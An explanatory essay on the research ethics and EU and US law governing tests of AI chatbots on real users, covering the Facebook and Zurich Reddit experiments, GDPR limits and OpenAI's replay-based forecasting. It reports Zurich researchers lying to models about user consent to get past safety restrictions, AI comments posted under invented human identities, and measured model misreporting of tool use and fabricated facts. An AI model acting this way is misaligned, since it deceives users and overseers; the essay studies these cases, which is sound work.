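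**Information afterwards.** After the study, researchers must tell people what they need to know, whenever this is appropriate. Psychologists call this debriefing. Athabasca University's *Principle H* explains that it should also correct any false beliefs the study left behind. The advisory committee thought debriefing was unnecessary in most studies of existing records, but sometimes ethically required after deception.

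The Common Rule also lets researchers ask people for "broad consent" to future studies that use their identifiable information. If someone refuses, a review board cannot waive her consent to that use. A user who turns off a chatbot's data setting has refused something very similar, although the setting does not legally count as broad consent, which requires telling people about the risks, the types of research and how long researchers may use the data. The rule makes no exception for valuable studies, so it is stricter than Thomson, who thought that rescuers could sometimes override a refusal.

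Deception needs a further justification. *The Belmont Report* lets researchers leave out part of the truth only if the study requires it, any hidden risks are no more than minimal, and they plan to debrief participants when appropriate. They must answer direct questions truthfully. The Common Rule exempts some brief and harmless experiments on adults who agree in advance, but a deceptive one qualifies only if the participants have agreed to be misled. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, which Texas State University's *Research Ethics* reproduces, also requires psychologists to let people withdraw their data once they learn of the deception.

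Researchers can find out beforehand how people are likely to react to a deceptive study. Athabasca University's *Principle E* recommends describing the whole study, including the deception, to a separate group and asking whether they would take part. If more than perhaps 5% would refuse, going ahead is unwise. Researchers can also forewarn volunteers, who agree to a study that may deceive them and learn the details later.

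### Why most company testing falls outside the rules

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A developer that tests its own chatbot with its own money usually doesn't have to follow it, whatever the risk to users. State law can go further. Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people, regardless of who funds it, and in 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook had broken that law.

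Even an organisation bound by the Common Rule need not follow it for work that is not "research", which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. HHS guidance distinguishes research from quality improvement. Under that guidance, hospitals are not doing research if they adopt a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then check their records to see whether errors have fallen, but they may be if they try an untested treatment partly to establish whether it works. A plan to publish does not settle whether a project is research. NIH's *QA QI vs. Research* (2026), from the US government's medical research agency, likewise treats a project as probably outside the rules if the agency undertakes it to immediately improve its own services.

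A developer that checks whether last week's repair to a filter worked resembles the hospitals with the known procedure. A developer that randomly gives lonely users a warmer or cooler chatbot to learn how companionship affects them is doing research on people by any ordinary standard. Many safety tests fall into both categories, because they examine one product and also teach the developer something about models in general. *The Belmont Report* recommends review of any activity that contains an element of research, which would include much safety testing.

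The Common Rule's definition of a "human subject" leaves another gap. Giving a user a different model for research counts as an intervention, because it manipulates her environment, but analysing old conversations does not involve human subjects if the researchers can't readily tell who wrote them. A developer that removed users' identities could therefore comply with the rule even if it broke its promise to those who had turned off the data setting.

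### The Menlo Report

Computing research can also harm people the researcher collects no information about. Suppose a security researcher takes control of a network of hacked computers to study the criminals who run it, and accidentally shuts some of the computers down. If one of those computers belongs to a clinic, its patients may suffer, but they are not human subjects under the Common Rule.

The US Department of Homeland Security responded to such problems with *The Menlo Report* (2012), which applies Belmont's three principles to research on information and communication technology and adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. A companion document, Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey's *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (2013), is meant to help researchers foresee direct and indirect harm to people. The researcher with the hacked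 computers would have to consider the effect on the clinic before sending any commands. The breach of Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation would also count as a harm of the research, even though nobody was studying Hugging Face.

The Menlo principles are not binding. When the department asked for comments on them, EPIC (2012), an American privacy organisation, urged it to follow federal privacy laws instead of adopting unenforceable principles that gave individuals few rights.

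What counts as harm is also disputed. In *Beyond IRBs*, Tene and Polonetsky (2021) describe some people who recognise only financial loss as a privacy harm and others who regard any collection of data as an insult to dignity. Two well-known experiments on internet users fall between these positions, because they took no one's money but made many people feel used.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

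For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread between friends online. Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out whenever the feed loaded. For control groups, Facebook left out a similar number of posts at random.

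Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock in the journal *PNAS* in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Alpert and Adams write in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (2025) that Facebook intended to make users feel emotions including fear and depression. That overstates what Facebook did and found, since the study counted words, and a change of one word in a thousand is weak evidence that anyone's mood changed.

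Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its review board did not need to examine the study because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results. The paper argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, but Facebook did not add "research" to the policy's listed uses until May 2012, four months after the experiment. *PNAS* later published an expression of concern, in which the journal accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but said that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused, and Facebook announced a stricter internal review process in October 2014.

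Of the waiver criteria, the study best meets the one on identity, because software counted the words and the researchers did not need to read anybody's posts. It also has a reasonable case on risk, because the average effect was tiny and Facebook's ranking software already hid many posts every day. But anyone who used Facebook in English could be selected, and an average effect is weak evidence of what a week of gloomier posts does to a depressed teenager.

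Practicability is harder to judge. Telling users that Facebook was hiding cheerful posts to see whether they would write gloomier ones would have ruined the experiment. The experiment also needed many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a researcher needs about 16/*d*² people in each, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals. The largest effects in the study had a *d* of 0.02, which means about 40,000 people per group. A university would have struggled to recruit that many, but Facebook had hundreds of millions of users. It could have asked for volunteers and told them the details of the experiments later, although volunteers might not have been typical users.

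Facebook's study did worst on debriefing. The company knew whose feeds it had changed and could have messaged those users when the week ended, but users learned of the experiment from the press two years later. The anger that followed also suggests that many would have objected to a waiver of consent, which counts against the study on rights and welfare.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there to measure how persuasive a language model could be. They used 34 accounts, by Alpert and Adams's count, and told nobody that an AI was writing. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the accounts' invented identities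 included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The team's draft paper claimed that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. Some of the AI's comments used a model's guesses about the user's age, race, gender, politics and location. These comments succeeded in 18% of cases, compared with 17% for those without such guesses. Alpert and Adams doubt the results because the study did not control for other bots on the forum, so some of the users who appeared to change their minds may have been bots.

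A university ethics committee had approved the project, but Alpert and Adams write that the approval covered arguments based on users' values, and that the researchers never sought approval for switching to personalised replies. The university later said the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The researchers also falsely told the language models that the users had given informed consent, to get past the models' safety restrictions.

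The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the project had produced important insights and its risks were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said it would review such studies more strictly.

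The team argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Labelling each comment might have affected the results, because people may judge a comment differently if they know an AI wrote it. But the team could still have recruited people who agreed to debate strangers, some of whom might be programs, and told them afterwards which ones were.

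As another alternative, the moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the same forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who had not agreed. According to Alpert and Adams, OpenAI recruited testers to judge the arguments. That is not quite the same experiment, since a paid tester who calls an argument persuasive may not have changed his own mind. The Zurich team would still have learned a good deal from it about how persuasive the models were.

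The team could also have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. A reader of the article commented that the moderators would probably have refused, but that "They will say no" is never an acceptable reason not to ask. This comment is the strongest reply to the defence, because the forum's rule already amounted to a refusal.

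Swiss researchers are not generally subject to the Common Rule, but the study would have failed its criteria on practicability and on rights and welfare. Using guesses about users' personal details is also hard to defend, since comments without them worked almost as well, although the team could not have known that in advance. The researchers did more than Facebook by telling the moderators about the study once it was over, but the moderators, who were volunteers, had to inform the community themselves.

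Critics and the university disagreed most about risk. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the description "low risk" and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. In the team's favour, people who argue online already encounter liars and, increasingly, bots, so an AI-written comment may be no worse. But if boards reason like this, they will count more deception as minimal risk as deception online becomes more common. The comparison also leaves out the harm to the forum. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether its members would still trust that they were talking to people. The Menlo principles capture this harm better than the Common Rule does.

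### The A/B illusion

In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, the legal scholar and bioethicist Michelle Meyer argues that critics of studies done without consent are often wrong to assume that experimenting on people is more suspect than simply deciding what happens to them. She and the psychologist Christopher Chabris imagined a chief executive who wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if the company told them what colleagues their age were saving. The executive may send that information to everyone, or to nobody, on a hunch, but if she sends it to a random half of them to find out whether it works, people are outraged that she is experimenting on her staff.

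Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of objecting to a test that sends half of employees letter A and half letter B, even though sending everyone either letter would be acceptable. She sees no reason for outrage at such a test. Employees also haven't consented to the unknown effects when an employer sends everyone the same letter on a hunch, and the hunch may be wrong. When the economist John Beshears and colleagues tested letters telling employees about their coworkers' savings, the information led some low savers to save less.

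She limits the argument to low-risk tests of how a practice affects the people subject to it, and only when asking for consent would spoil the result, not merely be inconvenient. She excludes tests that serve an unrelated scientific question or help a company extract more money from its users. The last exclusion partly meets an objection from Ryan Calo, a law professor, that companies sometimes experiment for that purpose. She also favours debriefing participants and having the study reviewed by people with less at stake in it, and thinks the Facebook researchers should have arranged both.

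With those limits, Meyer's argument gives Facebook a partial defence. The company was already choosing what people saw, and she thinks that a company with conflicting evidence about whether its product harms users has a responsibility to find out. The argument is a much weaker defence of the Zurich team. The university would not otherwise have posted AI comments on the forum, so the users would have been left alone.

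Meyer, Chabris and colleagues tested how people judge experiments that compare policies. Their 16 studies, published in 2019, had 5,873 participants and covered areas such as health care, self-driving cars and poverty relief. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and either prints it on their badges, hangs it up as a poster, or runs a randomized comparison of the two methods. Participants often rated the comparison as less appropriate than either policy on its own. The effect was as strong among relevant professionals as among other people.

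Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn offered a simpler explanation. Suppose half the participants rate badges 5 and posters 1, while the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages 3. If everyone rates an experiment the same as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 1, even though nobody objects to experimenting itself. In the researchers' own studies of corporate experiments, people did not dislike an experiment more than they disliked its worst condition.

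Patrick Heck, Chabris, Duncan Watts and Meyer tested this explanation by asking each participant to judge both policies and the experiment. In five studies with 1,955 people, published in 2020, participants often disapproved of the experiment even when they approved of both policies. This answers the statistical objection but doesn't show how common the effect is. In 2023 Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis reported that the effect did not appear to generalise to other scenarios.

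Surveys also can't show that the people who object are mistaken. An employee may accept bad decisions from her boss as part of the job and still resent being studied in secret. But the findings complicate decisions for boards that ask whether people would object to a waiver. If some people object to almost any experiment, a board that defers to them will block harmless comparisons that could improve a product, while one that dismisses every objection as an illusion will approve more studies like the one in Zurich. The board should therefore find out whether people object to one of the things they might receive, to being deceived about it, or only to the comparison. Objections only to the comparison deserve the least weight.

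### Safety tests on live chatbot users

Suppose a developer secretly gives 1% of its users a new model for a week to see whether it gives dangerous advice less often than the old one. The developer could easily meet the criterion on identifiable information, because it can study what the model did without knowing who was asking. Debriefing is easy too, since software can notify every account in the test without anyone learning the users' names.

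How a test affects users' rights and welfare depends on what they have chosen and what the developer has told them. A subscriber who selected a particular model because she trusts it would probably object to the developer secretly replacing it. The developer could describe the test to a separate sample of users and ask whether they would have agreed. If it plans to study users' conversations, it should leave out anyone who has turned off the setting that lets it use their data, by analogy with the Common Rule's bar on waiving consent after a refusal.

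Whether the risk is minimal depends on what the developer already knows. If it is comparing two wordings of a medical warning that have both passed earlier tests, and it would be willing to give either to everyone, the risk to most people is low and Meyer's argument applies. But if it is running the test because it does not know whether the new model is dangerous, it can't claim to know that the risk is minimal. It can reduce the uncertainty by testing the model on invented prompts and old conversations before it exposes anyone.

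Most secret tests on live users would fail the practicability requirement, because developers could run them with consenting volunteers instead. Evaluation awareness is a reason to hide a test from the model, but users can still know about it. Volunteers can join a testing programme and then chat as usual without anyone telling the model. A large developer would not find it hard to recruit enough of them. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages, it needs about 300,000 messages, which 10,000 volunteers sending ten messages a day would produce in three days.

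The developer has a better argument for testing without consent when volunteers differ from other users in a way that affects the result. Someone in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to have joined a testing programme, and people who have joined may talk to the chatbot differently. The HHS committee accepts that kind of bias as a reason for a waiver. But a bad answer could lead to that person's death, so giving them an untested model would not meet the minimal-risk criterion. The users least like the volunteers are often the ones the developer has least right to expose to risk without asking. For these users, the developer would have to use other methods, such as having clinicians play patients, or compare only responses that clinicians already consider equally safe.

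## What does data protection law allow?

American research rules don't treat people as research subjects when a company analyses their old conversations and can't readily identify them. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. It applies whenever an organisation uses personal data, meaning information about someone who can be identified. Storing a conversation counts as use, and so does running a new model on it.

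Suppose a man in Lyon asks a chatbot whether his sister, who takes lithium for bipolar disorder, can also take ibuprofen, which can raise lithium to a toxic level. The developer keeps the conversation so the man can reread it, and a month later wants to replay his question to check whether its next model gives the right warning. The EU's AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law. Testers must still obey other EU law, so the GDPR is the main legal limit on the replay.

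### Purpose limitation

Under the principle of purpose limitation, organisations must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. A developer could name safety testing as a purpose from the start, but would have to describe it reasonably precisely. In 2013, Europe's data protection regulators advised that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague.

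If the developer did not name testing, it must compare the new purpose with the original one. The GDPR lists five factors to consider:

- the link between the two purposes
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation)

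In the Lyon case the link is fairly close, because the man wanted safe advice and the test checks whether the next model gives it. The consequences are small if only software reads the conversation and the results never reach the team that suspends accounts. But he was asking about a relative's psychiatric illness, which counts against the developer. The developer still has a reasonable case, though it would be much weaker if the man had turned off the data setting, because the context would then include a refusal.

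The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, if the researchers apply suitable safeguards. A draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, would confirm that researchers don't have to compare the two purposes. These easier rules give developers an incentive to describe their tests as science. The GDPR's preamble favours a broad reading of "scientific research" that includes privately funded work, so a study of why models miss drug interactions might qualify. A check on whether one product is ready for release looks more like quality control. The Council wants to add a definition of scientific research (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

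### The choice of legal basis

Every use of personal data also needs one of six legal bases. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's regulators, says in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models that there is no hierarchy among the six and that each organisation has to identify the one that fits. The GDPR's preamble suggests that a compatible new use can rest on the original basis, but that basis may not cover the new use. The developer's contract with the man in Lyon allows it to process his question in order to answer it, but testing next month's model isn't necessary for answering him.

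A legal obligation is no better as a basis. The AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to use customers' conversations to do so. Consent would work if the man actively and freely agreed to this particular use. A setting that is on by default does not count as consent, because he may never have seen it.

Most developers are therefore left with legitimate interests as their legal basis. The EDPB accepts that this basis can support the development and use of AI models. However, the law firm CMS stresses in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* that a developer cannot rely on it by default.

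### Interest, necessity and balance

European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) explains that a developer relying on legitimate interests must pass every part of a three-part test and bears the burden of proof throughout.

First, it has to identify an interest that is lawful, real and precisely stated. Finding out before release whether a model gives dangerous advice about combining medicines is specific enough to assess, but "safety" is too broad. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, the EDPB's examples of legitimate interests include a conversational agent that assists users and AI used to improve cybersecurity.

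The second part is necessity. An engineer who knows that ibuprofen can be dangerous with lithium can write a test question about it in a minute, so the developer does not need the man's conversation for this test. A developer looking for dangers that nobody has thought of cannot know in advance which conversations it needs, but it can still limit the replay to questions about medicines, draw a sample no larger than the search requires, and start with people who have agreed.

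Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against the rights and interests of the people in the data. Under the EDPB's opinion, this depends partly on what uses of their data those people can reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company and the context in which it obtained the data. Publishing a privacy notice does not by itself make a use expected. The opinion also describes measures that can change the outcome in a developer's favour, such as letting people opt out without giving a reason and leaving time for them to do so between collecting the data and using it.

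Testing is easier to defend under data protection law than training, which is the opinion's main subject. A trained model may retain personal details that someone can later extract, and the EDPB regards a model as anonymous only if such extraction is very unlikely. A replay leaves the model unchanged, so the developer can delete the copies and the results. The developer loses this advantage if its engineers use the failed conversations to train the next version.

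The EU may soon change part of this test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One provision would state that a company may rely on legitimate interests when it needs personal data to develop or operate AI. According to European Law Blog, the member states kept the provision in February 2026, reduced it to a comment in the preamble in May and restored it in September as Article 88 bis. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October.

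The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports the privacy group noyb's claim that companies would then be presumed to have an overriding interest, even for old chats and data about people who were never their customers. European Law Blog reads the provision more cautiously, in a way that fits the wording better. The provision refers back to the existing test, which would still include necessity and balance, but lawmakers would already have settled part of what each company now has to prove. A regulator might then find it harder to reject a vague appeal to "AI development". None of this is law yet. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects the European Parliament to adopt its own position in February, after which negotiations can begin.

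### The right to object and the impact assessment

When a company relies on legitimate interests under the GDPR, people can object for reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that outweigh their interests. In principle, the company can therefore override a refusal, whereas the American research rules forbid this once someone has refused broad consent. But the company must meet a higher standard than it did to rely on legitimate interests in the first place, and the objector does not have to prove anything about the company's plans.

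Someone who withdraws consent is better protected. The developer must stop any use that depended on the consent, and under EDPB guidance it cannot continue the same use by switching to legitimate interests. A setting that lets people opt out without giving a reason also offers more protection than the right to object. A company that offers such a setting and then ignores it, citing "compelling grounds", would breach the GDPR's separate fairness requirement, which forbids misleading people about what the company does with their data.

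Before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, the company must carry out a data protection impact assessment. Large-scale use of sensitive data always requires one. In the assessment, the company describes the plan, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and sets out how it will reduce them. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people affected. If the risk remains high, it must consult the regulator before it starts.

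The company must write down its reasons in an assessment before it knows the results, and a regulator can later ask to see them. But the company writes the assessment itself and need not publish it. If it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, nobody outside has to agree before the test begins.

### Sensitive conversations and people who never used the service

The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data that reveals someone's health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion or political opinions, among other things. The prohibition has exceptions, but legitimate interests is not one of them. A developer can therefore pass all three parts of the test and still break the law by replaying the conversation from Lyon.

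Explicit consent is the most obvious exception, but the man cannot give it for his sister. She has the same rights over her diagnosis as any customer, including the right to object, but she has no account or data settings and probably doesn't know the conversation exists. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, which she has not done. Others cover research and substantial public interests, where EU or national law provides for them.

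The prohibition can apply even if most chats contain nothing sensitive. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate sensitive items from the rest, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. A developer could filter out conversations about health, but the filter would first have to process them, and it would remove those in which bad advice does the most harm.

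The Digital Omnibus would add an exception for sensitive data in AI development. In a paper, the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested limiting it to "incidental and residual" processing. The exception could then help a developer who overlooked a few diagnoses in a set of programming questions, but not one who gathers conversations about medicines to test medical advice. A May 2026 draft went further by excluding data collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The October position adds safeguards to the proposed exception.

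The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data. In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, as Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains. A developer that strips names from a test set but keeps the originals can usually match the two, so the test set is still personal data for the developer, even if an outside laboratory could not identify anyone in it. Removing names protects people and counts in the developer's favour in the balancing test, but it rarely exempts the developer from the GDPR.

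### A written exception for detecting bias

The EU has already decided when a developer may use sensitive data, which is normally prohibited, to test an AI system for bias. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to use such data to find and correct bias. A provider may have to know which applicants are disabled to learn whether a system treats them worse.

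The part of the Digital Omnibus on the AI Act became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It deletes Article 10(5) and moves the permission to a new Article 4a. Use of the data must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions.

| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for a test on conversations |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | The developer must rule out invented conversations |
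| Technical limits on reuse, with state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation | Engineers cannot pass the set to a product team |
| Strict, documented control of access, with duties of confidentiality | Only authorised staff may read the conversations |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | Independent evaluators may be shut out |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The set cannot become a permanent benchmark |
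| A record of why sensitive data was strictly necessary and other data would not do | A regulator can check the reasoning afterwards |

The final text keeps the old article's safeguards but extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of all other AI systems and models, including ordinary chatbots. These organisations can use the permission only if the suspected bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

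The Commission's proposal had relaxed the "strictly necessary" requirement for those newly covered, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Council reinstated it with Parliament's support. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had also asked lawmakers to keep it, according to the National Law Review.

*AI Omnibus*, by the civil-society group ECNL, objects that the wider permission conflicts with the principles of necessity and proportionality, and that sensitive data is only one of many ways to tackle discrimination. The first condition partly addresses this objection, because a developer may not use sensitive data if other data would do. But the developer makes that judgement itself, and the new law lets many more companies make it.

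Article 4a is the part of EU data law that most closely resembles the ethical conditions for an override. It requires the use of data to be necessary and limits the intrusion, and lawmakers have already decided that correcting bias is a substantial public interest. It does not require the developer to tell people that it is using their data, though the GDPR's ordinary duties to inform them still apply. Its ban on access by other parties makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's conclusions.

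The permission does not cover safety tests in general. Article 4a might allow the developer to replay the conversation from Lyon if it suspects that its model gives worse advice to people with psychiatric diagnoses than to others. The article does not apply if the developer suspects that the model gives everyone bad advice about lithium, although the possible injury is the same.

### When the developer is only a processor

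Suppose a clinic builds a helpline for patients on the developer's model. The clinic decides why and how to use the patients' data, which makes it the controller. The developer is a processor because it handles the messages on the clinic's instructions, so it may not decide for itself to replay them on its next model. If it does, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use, and it needs its own legal basis and, for medical messages, an exception to the prohibition on processing sensitive data. It has probably also broken its contract with the clinic.

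A broader contract alone would not solve this, because the clinic needs a lawful reason to release the messages and cannot consent on its patients' behalf. Many software contracts let the supplier use "aggregated or anonymised" customer data to improve its products. But according to Mondaq, the EDPB's draft guidelines require a processor (here, the developer) to judge identifiability from the position of the controller (the clinic). So if the clinic can tell who wrote a message, the message is personal data for the developer too, even if the developer cannot identify the writer.

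Mondaq finds this hard to follow, because an independent company that received the same messages could treat them as anonymous. The Council's position is similar, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), another law firm's summary. The distinction is reasonable, since the developer has the messages only because patients trusted the clinic, and it should not gain a freedom that the clinic lacks.

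The clinic could instead instruct the developer to test the new model on a sample of messages before the helpline switches to it. The test would then help the clinic meet its duty to its patients, and the developer would report the results to the clinic. The clinic would still have to comply with the GDPR, and the developer could not keep the messages for its own research.

### Changed promises in the United States

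The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, though some states have their own. The main federal limit is a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A developer accused of unfairness could therefore cite the benefits of a safety test, but those benefits would not excuse deception.

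The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warned companies against quietly loosening their privacy terms to obtain data for AI. The agency objected to companies informing consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). It pointed to its case two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the company behind the reading course Hooked on Phonics. The FTC had charged the company with changing its privacy policy, without notice or consent, so that it could share customers' data with third parties. In 2023 the agency brought a similar charge against 1Health.io, a genetic testing company.

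A company can change its terms for data it has not yet collected if it tells people clearly, but it may not drop the promises it made when it collected the data it already has. AI companies have a strong business incentive to try to drop them, as the law firm Crowell & Moring observes in *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024).

A promise that "we will not train on your conversations" may also restrict testing on them, because the law judges a promise by what reasonable consumers understand, and many users would take this one to mean that the company leaves their conversations alone. The promise does not literally cover testing, since a replay does not change the model, and the FTC's examples mostly concern training. But Fox Rothschild's *AI, the FTC and consumer facing applications* (2024) reports that the agency also warned companies not to use "workarounds" to train or update models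 on data after promising not to. A developer that wants to keep the right to test should say so when it makes the promise.

The FTC's post is non-binding guidance, and the agency usually acts only after a suspected violation. This doctrine also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a developer that reserves the right to use every conversation for any business purpose never has to show that a use was necessary.

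### Where law and ethics part

Such a developer could search conversations about suicide for the closing lines that keep people chatting longest. If its terms were clear and no state law prohibited this, its users might be unable to claim deception, though they would have every reason to feel wronged. The GDPR has gaps too. It does not protect the dead, though member states may. If a user dies after a conversation about suicide, a developer might lawfully use the transcript to demonstrate its product, provided the transcript revealed nothing about living people, even though the user's family would have good reason to object.

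The law can also forbid a test that is morally justified. Suppose a developer can find a dangerous fault in its model's advice about HIV drugs only by replaying real conversations, and the people who ask for that advice have no pharmacist to consult. The developer takes every precaution and tells its users what it is doing. The replay might then meet all the ethical conditions for an override, but the GDPR would still prohibit it unless users gave explicit consent or another exception applied.

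That does not entitle the developer to go ahead. People reveal more to a chatbot when they can rely on the law to protect what they say, and a company that breaks the law because it trusts its own moral judgement is judging its own case. It would be better to ask lawmakers for an exception with strict conditions, like the one they wrote for bias. The same regulation also leaves room for evaluators to check whether a system can generate child abuse images, where national law gives them a defence. Until lawmakers write an exception for dangerous medical advice, the developer can ask people who take HIV drugs for explicit consent, remove what they say about anyone else, and have its model decline questions the developer could not test.

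## May developers replay users' conversations to test a new model?

OpenAI has published enough about its replays of ChatGPT conversations for outsiders to judge whether the replays meet the conditions for an override. Williams and colleagues describe the method, called Deployment Simulation, in five steps.

### How the replay works

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for current mortgage rates and then for the monthly payment on a loan. OpenAI draws a random sample of recent user messages that includes the payment request. Software removes account identifiers and identifying details, keeps the conversation up to and including that request, and deletes GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it. The candidate model, GPT-5.4, then writes a new answer.

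An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Another model then grades every answer against a fixed list, checking, for instance, whether GPT-5.4 claimed to have looked up a rate it had made up. The share of bad answers is OpenAI's forecast for the released model. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations with the new model the same way and compares the results.

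The candidate model writes only one answer per conversation, so the test cannot show how the user would have reacted. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI used about 700,000 of these, from after the release of GPT-5.4, to check its forecasts. The study excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, users whose settings did not allow model improvement and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The forecasts and the real rates both come from this filtered traffic, so neither measures how often the model fails people who have opted out.

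### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI tracked 20 behaviours, of which 11 involve harmful content, such as help with violence, and nine involve misaligned conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely, as these rates per 100,000 answers show.

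| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate its use of tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted fewer fabricated facts and less calculator hacking (OpenAI's name for GPT-5.1 presenting calculations as web searches), but both became more common, and the actual rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the predicted rate.

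OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but according to the paper, the team filed two sets of forecasts, and the published figures come from the second. The team filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed the second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Nobody could have fitted the second set to the results, but OpenAI did not have it when it decided to release the model. The first set did not significantly beat either of the two simpler methods the team used for comparison.

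One of those methods assumes that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Even the revised forecasts were no better than this assumption overall, although they were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The other method uses "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases where the rate for a category of harmful content changed by at least that much. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. So the replay is useful mainly when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

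Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Changes in what users asked mattered less. If the simulation had matched the product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can therefore improve its forecasts considerably by engineering a more realistic simulation, without using more people's conversations.

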